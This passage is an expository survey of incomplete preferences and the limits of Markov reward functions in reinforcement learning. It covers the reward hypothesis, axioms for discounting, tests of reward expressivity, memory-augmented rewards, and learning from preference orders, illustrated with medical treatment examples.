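The example also shows that we can compare few lotteries using only a ranking of outcomes. One lottery is better than another only if its average is higher whatever numbers we give the outcomes, provided they preserve the ranking. Drago and colleagues apply the same test to policies. To choose well under uncertainty, the doctor needs at least rough bounds on the sizes of her gains and losses.

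### When beliefs are incomplete too

An agent may be unsure about probabilities as well as utilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues studied partially ordered preferences, a line of research Savage had expected to be unproductive. They represented an agent's preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. The agent prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every pair.

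These sets can have a surprising shape. Suppose two doctors have to advise a patient together. On a scale from 0 for no recovery to 1 for a full recovery, they disagree about the value of a partial recovery and about the chance that the illness is mild:

| | Chance of mild illness | Utility of partial recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second doctor | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

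One treatment brings a partial recovery if the illness is mild and no recovery otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first doctor and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second. Another treatment gives a 20% chance of a full recovery whatever the form of the illness, so both doctors value it at 0.2 and prefer it. But if they compromise by averaging their beliefs and values, the first treatment is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they recommend the treatment they both consider worse.

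No other compromise would work either. The same three researchers proved that if two agents differ in both beliefs and values but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes, the only probability–utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the agents' own two.

The theorem assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without this assumption, the doctors can average their expected utilities instead, which keeps the treatments at 0.16 and 0.2. This amounts to giving each form of the illness a probability of 1/2 and valuing a partial recovery at 0.32 if the illness is mild and 0.68 if it is severe. The doctors may find this an odd position to adopt jointly, since neither thinks the value of a partial recovery depends on the form of the illness.

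### Maximal options that are never best

Suppose two utility functions represent a person's preferences and assign her three options the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No option beats another under both functions, so all three are maximal. The philosopher Isaac Levi favoured a stricter rule called *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible function.

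If every weighted average of the two functions is admissible, then with weight w on the first function the three options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two options is always worth at least 5, so the third is never best and E-admissibility rules it out, although maximality permits it.

A coin toss between the first two options has an expected utility of 5 under both functions, so anyone who can toss a coin has a better option than (4, 4) under both. She might object that the toss will leave her with 10 on one function and 0 on the other, while (4, 4) gives her something on both. If the functions represent the interests of two people, this may be a good reason to choose (4, 4), but the reason is then a concern for fairness that neither function includes. If the functions already cover everything she cares about and she accepts independence, she should toss the coin. The case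 for (4, 4) is stronger when she can't toss a coin, because no available option is then better under both functions.

When she can choose any mixture of her options, the two rules largely agree. Evren proves that an option is then maximal exactly when it is best under some weighting, provided A counts as strictly better than B only if every function ranks A above B. He also describes the pattern in the example, where a person can't rank three lotteries but prefers an even mixture of two of them to the third. His representation allows such preferences, and his stricter standard for choices rules out the third lottery.

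Which options are E-admissible depends on whether averages of the original functions count. If the third option gets (6, 6) instead, it scores 6 under equal weights and each of the others scores 5, but it isn't best under either function alone. A rule that allowed only the two original functions would forbid it, even though it beats the coin toss on both. That seems too strict for someone who is only unsure how to weigh two values. For the two doctors, however, averaging beliefs and values separately would overturn a preference they share, so we can't assume that every average is admissible.

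A weight of zero can also make the rule permit a worse option. If two options get (5, 3) and (5, 4), the second is better under the definition of a multi-utility representation because it ties on the first function and scores higher on the other. With all the weight on the first function, the two options tie, and the rule permits either. Requiring a positive weight on every function prevents this. It also excludes no maximal options if there are finitely many functions and the available options are all the mixtures of a finite list. Evren credits Aumann with a result of this kind. Aumann (1964) reported, in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that one of his theorems was false as stated but true if a finite number of linear functions defines the order.

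Evren's own definition avoids the problem in a different way. (5, 4) doesn't count as strictly better than (5, 3) because it isn't higher on every function, so a person may choose either. He accepts this drawback because the definition lets him find all the maximal options by maximizing one function at a time, which seems reasonable for an economist predicting someone's choices. The rule is less attractive to the person choosing, who may end up with (5, 3) when they could have had the extra point without giving anything up.

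## Which preferences over behaviour a single reward function can express

A designer who wants a program to pursue a goal usually has to turn the goal into rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested in 2004 that this is always possible. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

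Rewards can always single out one policy that takes a fixed action in each state, much as the doctor's 1s and 0s did. It is harder to say whether they can also rank policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* argues that designers need such a ranking because programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the rewards should at least favour better imperfect policies over worse ones.

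### Six numbers or sixty million

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also applies to trajectories. If a doctor's preferences among lotteries over trajectories satisfy the four axioms, she has a utility function that gives each trajectory a number. A reward function is much more restrictive. Suppose she treats a patient for ten weeks, the illness is mild or severe each week, and she chooses one of three treatments each week. There are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible trajectories, and a utility function can give each of them any number. A *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, has just six numbers, one for each combination of severity and treatment. Together with the discount factor, they determine the value of every trajectory.

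This rules out some sensible preferences. The doctor might think a second X-ray does more harm than the first because the doses build up. But if every X-ray has the same reward and there is no discounting, two are exactly twice as bad as one, so she would have to be indifferent between one X-ray for certain and a coin toss between none and two.

### Axioms that turn utilities into sums

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the extra axioms that would justify adding up rewards. Pitis applied them to *prospects*, each a state paired with the policy the agent will follow from there, because trajectories seemed too ambiguous. For example, if a climber takes a foolish risk and survives, we could judge the climb by what happened or by what could have happened.

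Pitis assumed that earlier history doesn't affect preferences, kept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and added three more:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there. A doctor violates this if she prefers one plan because of how it would treat severe patients, when under either plan no patient ever becomes severe.
- *Dynamic consistency*: if two plans begin with the same action, taking that action doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. A patient violates this if he prefers a plan with months of exercise before his operation, but prefers rest once the operation is over.
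- *Horizon continuity*: following a plan for long enough before switching to another is almost the same, in utility, as following it forever. Someone who values only lifelong abstinence violates this, because fifty years without a drink are worth nothing to her if she then has one.

Under these axioms, the utility of taking action a in state s and following policy Π afterwards is

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

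where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. This resembles the usual formula for action values, but the discount factor Γ can vary with the state and action. It can even be greater than 1, provided that the distant future still fades in the long run.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. With a fixed discount factor γ, jumping one step later is worth γ times the value of jumping now plus 1 − γ times the value of staying on the current path forever. If jumping from the middle path is worth 80 now and 70 one step later, γ must be 0.875, because 0.875 × 80 + 0.125 × 0 = 70. If jumping from the high path is worth 70 now and 60 one step later, γ must be 0.5, because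 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. No fixed discount factor fits both paths, though the preferences don't look irrational. If we set γ to 0.9 and choose rewards that fit the jump values, staying on the high path forever is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

A fixed discount factor can still lead to the right policy. Pitis proved that for any γ below 1, some reward function keeps the optimal policy optimal and preserves its value. This reward function misvalues only worse policies, so the errors matter only to an agent that doesn't find the best one.

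Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar formula for lotteries over finite trajectories with one extra axiom. Under this axiom, called memorylessness, what has already happened doesn't change which future the agent prefers. A diner who prefers fish to steak unless she had fish for lunch violates it, at least if the state doesn't include her lunch. Each transition t then needs two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. Shakerinava and colleagues later combined memorylessness with vector utilities.

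To get an ordinary sum of rewards, with no multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. The past must not change how strongly the agent prefers one future to another, even when those futures are only some of the prizes in a larger lottery. One consequence is that a better first half followed by a better second half makes a better whole. Suppose a traveller values a party at 3 and a quiet evening at 2, but a party leaves her enjoying the next day only a tenth as much. She can spend that day at a museum (10) or a beach (8). She prefers the museum after either evening, so she satisfies memorylessness. But the party and the museum are worth 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, while the quiet evening and the beach are worth 2 + 8 = 10, so she violates additivity.

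Their strongest axiom, *path-obliviousness*, requires that only the start and end of a trajectory matter. They consider it reasonable for chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not for gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the change in a potential from start to end, much like the total of shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

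Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, dropped the assumption that the agent can see the state and started with preferences among lotteries over histories of observations and actions. In their account, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view but point out that it is only one of several.

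Bowling and colleagues' added axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting an event t before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. They state this using lotteries instead of utilities. When γ(t) is 1, for instance, an agent facing two futures with equal probability doesn't mind which of them t delays, even if one is far better. A hiker who cares twice as much about the quality of her dinner after a long walk violates the axiom, because her γ would be 2. She could still satisfy memorylessness, which allows any positive multiplier.

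| Axiom added | Utility of event t followed by future τ |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(τ), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end of τ) − φ(start of t) |

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may depend on the event, if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference. They also checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. On their reading, the reward hypothesis is true of goals that satisfy all five axioms and false of the rest. Letting the discount factor vary is a real concession, since standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed one.

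### Choosing differently in two states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from tasks instead of axioms and asked whether any reward function would fit them. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is
- a partial order on policies, which might rank some as excellent, others as good and others as unacceptable
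- a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length, which might favour reaching a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must make them all optimal from the starting state and every other policy worse. To express a partial order, it must preserve every ranking in the order. Like Aumann's utility functions, it can rank pairs that the order leaves unranked in any way.

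Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward function expresses. Abel and Ho later restated the result for acceptable policies as holding in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a designer can give the acceptable actions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

Two states are enough for a counterexample. Suppose a doctor alternates between two wards, and the pharmacy has only enough of drug A for one ward and enough of drug B for one ward. She should use different drugs in the two wards, but it doesn't matter which goes where. Let AB be the policy of using A in ward 1 and B in ward 2. The acceptable policies are AB and BA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and BB. Her choice of drug doesn't affect which ward she visits next, so the total discounted number of visits to each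 ward, n₁ and n₂, is the same under every policy. The policies' values are

V(AB) = n₁r(1, A) + n₂r(2, B)
V(BA) = n₁r(1, B) + n₂r(2, A)
V(AA) = n₁r(1, A) + n₂r(2, A)
V(BB) = n₁r(1, B) + n₂r(2, B).

The first two values contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If AB and BA are both optimal, with value V*, then V(AA) and V(BB) add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both must equal V*. Any rewards that make the acceptable policies optimal therefore make the unacceptable ones optimal too.

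Suppose the acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. No reward function can meet even this weaker requirement here, because the two sums would no longer be equal. The requirement can be met if BB is the only unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives BB the lowest value, although AA then has a higher value than AB and BA.

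In the paper's other two-state example, the agent never leaves the first state, but the designer cares what it would do in the second. Rewards can't express this preference because policies that differ only in the second state have the same value. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, since the two policies produce identical histories. The example with two wards is more troubling because its policies lead to different behaviour and the designer has a good reason to care about the difference. Bowling and colleagues accept that such a preference violates temporal γ-indifference.

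### Testing whether a reward function exists

Abel and colleagues also found a fast way to tell whether a task has a suitable reward function. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, list the policies that differ from it in exactly one state and are not themselves acceptable. Abel and colleagues call these the "fringe".
2. Calculate how often each acceptable and fringe policy visits each state, discounting later visits. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
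3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require that value to exceed the value of every fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no reward function does.

Checking the fringe is enough because changing the action in a single state can improve any policy that is not optimal. Every condition is linear in the rewards, so step 4 is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The method requires that rewards can take any value. If the designer can use only a limited set of values, a version of the problem is NP-hard.

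The same approach can search for one reward function that works in several environments. It may not find one even if each environment has a suitable reward function for the task, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the program will operate in may be unable to write its rewards.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and recorded what fraction a reward function could express. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every condition, some sets could not be expressed. More could be expressed when the acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value. The clearest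 trend was that fewer sets could be expressed as the policies in them became more different, although they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they used.

We should expect that trend, because each state has a fixed set of best actions, and the optimal policies are all those that choose only from these sets. So if every policy visits all four states, two policies can be the only optimal ones only if they differ in a single state. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, and each differs in a single state from eight of the 80 others, so only 10% of all pairs meet this condition.

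In a second experiment, a program had to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire, and its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, when the program was next to the fire, it made a safe move at right angles to the way forward and relied on slipping to make progress. It quickly learned one of these policies from rewards designed with the linear program. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it still behaved slightly differently after it had stopped improving.

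### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* examines three classes of goal that designers might have. The first involves several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for safety. The paper proves that a single reward function can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining several reward functions only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum.

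A single reward function generally can't express maximin, which judges each policy by its lowest total across objectives. Suppose one policy earns 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and another earns 0 and 10. Under maximin, both score 0, while an even mixture of the two scores 5. Under a single reward function, the mixture's expected total is the average of the two policies' totals, so the mixture can't beat both. A single reward function also can't express lexicographic priorities or minimum thresholds, except in special cases such as when one objective makes no difference.

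Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with thresholds to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose a doctor wants as much comfort as possible while keeping the average risk of a complication at or below 1%. A gentle treatment has a comfort of 2 and a risk of 0.5%, and a strong one has a comfort of 5 and a risk of 1.5%. She prefers the gentle one because the strong one breaks her limit. If each treatment is instead mixed with a 50% chance of a placebo that has no risk and no effect on comfort, the gentle mixture averages a comfort of 1 and a risk of 0.25%, and the strong mixture averages 2.5 and 0.75%. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the strong one. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which requires her preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

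The second class is aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a total reward of 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists would apply a curved function to the totals, so that each extra unit counts for less. The paper proves that no new Markov reward function can do this in general. If two reward functions rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in zero point and scale. An exception is an environment where only one path leads to each state, so the last state determines everything that came before it. The designer can then put the whole curved total on the last step, but she needs to know the environment in detail, and the rewards may not work anywhere else.

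Risk-averse agents often need to know how they have done so far. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose we score a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The best policy therefore depends on the first reward, and an agent that sees only the current state can't follow it unless that state records the first reward.

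The paper's third class is *modal* goals, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent doesn't have to go back, so you can't tell from the states it visits whether it has obeyed. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalize the others. But no ordinary reward function expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible. This is a problem for designers who train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world, where a door may lock behind it.

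### Comparing ways to specify a goal

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares Markov rewards with 16 alternatives. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods. The result is a partial order, since in many pairs neither method is at least as expressive as the other.

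For example, a designer can write a formula in temporal logic, such as "never enter this room", and rank policies by their probability of satisfying it. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of entering at each step will almost certainly enter eventually, so it scores 0, while a robot that never enters scores 1. Discounted rewards can't separate the two so sharply, because a tiny change in a policy changes its value only slightly. But when nothing is random, discounted rewards can rank three policies as best, middle and worst, while a formula can't, because each policy's trajectory either satisfies it or doesn't.

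Ranking policies by their long-run average reward per step ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. A designer who wants some event to have at least a 50% chance, but doesn't care how far above 50% it goes, can't express this even by giving every trajectory its own number, because if the event raises a trajectory's number, a higher chance of it is always better.

No method was both the most expressive and easy to optimize. Subramani and colleagues mostly did not consider how hard each method is to use, and they studied only policies that depend on the current state. Some of their results also assume unrealistic freedom in choosing rewards and functions. For instance, they show that applying a function to a single total reward is as expressive as giving every trajectory its own number. To do this, the designer chooses rewards so that no two trajectories have the same total, then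 uses the function to turn each total into any number. This is mathematically valid but hardly practical for programming a robot.

### Adding memory

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these examples leave something important out of the state. In the two-ward example, the state could include the last drug the doctor used. A reward of 1 for using a different drug from last time then solves the problem. She can start with either drug, and because she alternates between wards, each ward gets the same drug on every visit.

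If rewards can depend on the whole history, Bowling and colleagues show that any utility function u on histories will do. The reward for an event t after a history h is the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If one X-ray has a utility of −1 and two have −3, the first X-ray gets a reward of −1 and the second −2. Each reward is the change in utility, so the intermediate utilities cancel when we add up the rewards, which leaves the utility of the whole trajectory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits trajectory scores in the same way.

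This is a good defence against examples that violate only memorylessness or additivity, but not against goals that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The expected sum of any rewards satisfies independence, however much history they depend on. The doctor with a limit on average risk and the agent that subtracts three times the variance both violate independence. That agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0, but prefers a certain 0 to a coin toss between 2 and 0, which scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2. Rewards that depend on history can make the agent's best policy optimal, but they can't reproduce its whole ranking.

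Using full histories is also impractical. The doctor with six numbers would need a separate reward for each of the 60 million ten-week trajectories, and more for the shorter histories leading up to them. A program would rarely encounter the same history twice, so it couldn't learn much from experience. Pitis suggested treating histories as the same state if they lead to the same preferences about the future, but there can still be infinitely many such states.

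Adding a little memory to the state is usually enough for a reward function to express preferences that depend on past events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee only when somebody has asked for it. If its state doesn't record requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making coffee takes. Adding a yes-or-no entry for whether somebody has asked fixes this. Earlier methods needed a designer who already knew the environment and the rewards, but the paper's algorithms learn what to remember.

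A *reward machine* is a more general kind of memory. It has a finite number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and determines the reward from its current state and the latest event. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that the rewards become Markov once the agent's state includes the machine's state. But a finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a goal that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a room. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a richer language that supports counting. Standard reward machines also can't represent noisy rewards, but the stochastic version in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) can.

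An agent whose goal depends on its total reward may need to know only one number besides its current state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a running total of its past rewards, called its *stock*. After each reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ, where dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Knowing its state and stock, the agent can aim for a particular total or protect itself against the worst outcomes without remembering anything else. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various target scores. But some of these goals require the agent to track the whole probability distribution of its future total, not just its average.

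A program that combines several objectives may need extra memory even when each objective has ordinary rewards. Suppose it serves two people equally, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. After five steps, the first person's factor is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the second's is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, so the program should give the first person about 19 times as much weight. It therefore has to track how much time has passed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that one extra number per objective is enough, whereas storing the whole history would make the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length.

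These remedies work only if someone knows what to add to the state and the agent can keep track of it. For the robot that must always be able to return to the start, it would be useful to add whether a way back still exists. The reward function is then easy to write, but determining whether a way back exists requires knowing which doors lock.

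## Planning and learning without a single scalar

A program that maximizes reward gives each trajectory a numerical score, averages the scores to compare policies, and uses the averages to choose actions. Without numerical scores, it needs another way to do each of these. Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed a method in which the designer supplies a partial order on trajectories, which determines an order on policies. The program then learns from simulations to rank the actions in each state instead of scoring them.

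### Comparing policies

Because of chance, a policy can lead to many trajectories, so comparing two policies means comparing two probability distributions over trajectories. One of the paper's examples has four outcomes. D is the best, A is the worst, and B and C lie in between but are not ranked against each other.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, chance of this outcome | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
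| Policy 2, chance of this outcome | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy 1, chance of this or better | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2, chance of this or better | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Policy 1's chance of "B or better" is the chance of B plus the chance of D. C doesn't count, because nobody has ranked it against B. Policy 1 does at least as well as policy 2 in every column of the last two rows, so it *dominates* policy 2. This test, which Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted from a 1987 paper by William Massey, doesn't require utilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it, so there may be several optimal policies.

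However, the test can favor the wrong policy. Suppose one policy leads to D with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.6, and another leads to B with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.2. Both have a 0.4 chance of "B or better" and of "C or better", and only the first can reach D, so the first dominates. Yet it ends in A, the worst outcome, three times as often. For someone who values A at 0, B and C at 0.9 and D at 1, the first policy has an expected value of 0.4 and the second 0.72. The first policy would no longer dominate if the test also compared the chances of avoiding A.

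In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli use the stricter test we applied to lotteries, which requires one policy to have at least as high an expected utility as another under every utility function that fits the preferences over trajectories. If those preferences rank every trajectory, we can run the test by listing the trajectories from best to worst and checking, for every n, that the first policy is at least as likely as the second to produce one of the n best. This takes time proportional to the number of trajectories.

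Even a complete ranking of trajectories gives only a partial order on policies, because for many pairs, neither policy passes the test against the other. In one of the paper's examples, the first policy produces the best and second-best of three trajectories with probability 0.5 each, while the second produces the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The second policy is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but the first is more likely to produce one of the top two. If the trajectories have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the first policy has an expected utility of 3 and the second 3.2. If the worst trajectory's utility is −2 instead, the first policy's expected utility is still 3, but the second's falls to 2.8.

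If the ranking leaves some pairs of trajectories uncompared, the first policy must pass the test under every complete ranking consistent with it. Twenty trajectories can have as many as 20! such rankings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Drago and colleagues found no fast method for this case and conjectured that the problem is hard.

But a theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965 provides a shortcut. It implies that the first policy dominates the second exactly when we can turn the second's probabilities into the first's by moving probability only to trajectories that are at least as good. In the table above, we can turn policy 2 into policy 1 by moving 0.1 from A to C, 0.2 from A to D and 0.2 from B to D. Finding such moves is a network-flow problem, which computers can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the number of trajectories. By that measure, the conjecture seems to be wrong.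 The number of trajectories is a more serious obstacle. The patient treated for ten weeks has over 60 million possible trajectories, so even this faster test would take a long time.

A designer can also give up some accuracy and go back to rewards. Drago and colleagues describe a program that chooses utilities for the trajectories and Markov rewards together. The utilities must respect the ranking, with 1 for the best trajectory and 0 for the worst, and each trajectory's total reward should be as close as possible to its utility. If the ranking is complete and the squared errors add up to η, using the rewards loses at most 2√η in expected utility. An η of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.02. But this guarantee applies only to the utilities the program chose, and many others fit the same ranking. A person who cares unusually strongly about avoiding the worst trajectory could lose much more.

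### Learning to rank actions

The learning method of Fürnkranz and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that chooses actions at random, and take a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, simulate taking each action and then following the current policy.
3. Compare the simulated trajectories for each pair of actions, and record a preference if a statistical test shows that one action is better.
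4. Train a *label ranker* on these preferences. It has a separate classifier for each pair of actions, and it ranks the actions in a new state by adding up the classifiers' votes.
5. Adopt the policy that takes the top-ranked action in each state, and go back to step 2.

The program never compares actions in different states or calculates which policies dominate which. The dominance order is part of the theory behind the method, but the experiments used simpler comparisons.

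The first experiment used two standard control problems. In one, a program pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and it succeeds if the pole stays up for more than 1,000 steps. In the other, it drives a car back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley, and it succeeds if it needs fewer than 75 steps. Both problems have ordinary rewards, and the program preferred whichever action had the higher average total. An older method learned only from states where one action was clearly better than all the others. The new method could use any state where one action was clearly better than some other action, even if both were mediocre. The table shows the average share of sampled states that each method could use:

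| | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pole, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

A single clear winner was less likely when there were more actions. As the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, the older method's highest success rate fell, while the new method's stayed about the same. A third program, which used the new ranker but learned only from clear winners, also did worse than the new method. This suggests that the new method's advantage came from the extra comparisons.

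Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried simulating only two actions per state. The program still learned, but it needed more simulation. Simulating five actions in one state allows ten comparisons, while simulating two actions in each of five states takes twice as much simulation and allows only five comparisons.

This experiment shows that a program can learn from comparisons between second-rate actions. Those comparisons came from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a program can do without rewards.

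### Treating cancer without a penalty for death

The second experiment used no rewards. In its simple model of chemotherapy, a program chooses one of four doses each month for six months. Earlier researchers had used the same model with four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for a patient's death, and had noticed that these numbers strongly affected their results.

In the model, a high dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, which measures how ill the treatment makes the patient. If tumour size and toxicity both start at 1, a month on the highest dose changes them to 0.55 and 1.7, and a month on the lowest changes them to 1.63 and 0.62. The risk of death depends on their sum, which is 2.25 for both doses, so that risk doesn't show which dose is better.

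Fürnkranz and colleagues used a partial order instead of scores. A trajectory in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives in both, one trajectory is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity is no higher and its final tumour size is no larger. All other pairs are unranked, including any two trajectories that end in death. To compare two doses, the program simulated ten pairs of trajectories and recorded a preference if one dose produced the better trajectory significantly more often.

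The program learned from 1,000 simulated patients, and the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. They compared its policy with four policies that each gave a constant dose and one that chose doses at random. No random mixture of the constant policies could match the learned policy on both average toxicity and average tumour size, but one could beat the random doses on both. The learned policy also ranked best on deaths, and the researchers report that the differences were statistically significant.

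These results show that a program can learn a sensible treatment policy without a score for death. But the experiments didn't include a program that used the old scores, so we can't tell whether removing the −60 improved the treatment. The method also requires simulating the same patient many times with different doses, so using it for real patients would require an accurate model of them.

Counting wins also trades off death against other harms. If one dose kills 5% of patients but leaves the rest better off on both measures than a second dose that kills nobody, the first dose wins about 95% of the comparisons, so the program ranks it higher. A penalty of −60 may be arbitrary, but a doctor can see it and object to it more easily than to a tradeoff implied by counting wins.

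Win counts can even form a cycle. Suppose the first of three actions is equally likely to result in 2, 4 or 9, the second in 1, 6 or 8, and the third in 3, 5 or 7. The first action beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings of results, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. All three average 5, so a program that compared averages would rank them equally.

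### Planning backwards

A program with a reward function can plan backwards, working out the values of the last states first and using them to choose earlier actions. In each state, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value, a rule known as the Bellman equation. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a version of this equation for preferences, which they called the "key missing link" for extending their approach to a form of Q-learning.

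Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, found such a version for complete preferences between probability distributions over trajectories of a fixed length. The preferences must also be transitive and *consistent*. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, cannot make A's mixture better than B's. Under these conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal after every history that can occur. A policy is optimal if, after every such history, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would be no improvement. The usual Bellman equation is a special case.

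The conditions don't include continuity, so they cover a doctor who considers comfort only when the chances of survival are equal. Suppose that at a second visit she can prescribe either of two drugs, both with a 98% chance of survival but with comfort levels of 5 and 3. She would prescribe the more comfortable one. At the first visit, she can either discharge the patient, with a 97% chance of survival and a comfort level of 9, or arrange the second visit, which reduces comfort by 1. Planning backwards, she compares a 97% chance of survival and comfort of 9 with a 98% chance and comfort of 4, and arranges the visit. She can plan this way even though no reward function expresses her preferences in general.

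In another of the paper's examples, an agent considers any risk of some disaster unacceptable. It ranks safe options by expected utility, puts every risky option below them, and ranks risky options only by their chance of disaster. It may prefer one safe option to another but become indifferent if we add a 1% chance of disaster to both. This violates independence but not consistency, which requires only that the preference not reverse. An optimal policy therefore still exists.

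Completeness and transitivity do not by themselves guarantee that one policy is best at every stage. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, an agent can press a button after a coin toss. Before the toss, it wants a policy that never presses the button. Once it knows the coin has landed heads, it wants to press. Whatever the policy does after heads, the agent would prefer a different one either before the toss or after it.

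Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore show that an agent can plan without real-valued rewards, but they don't show that it can plan with gaps in its preferences, because their agent must be able to rank any two distributions over trajectories. That would be hard for a person, and comparing two distributions can take much more work than comparing two numbers.

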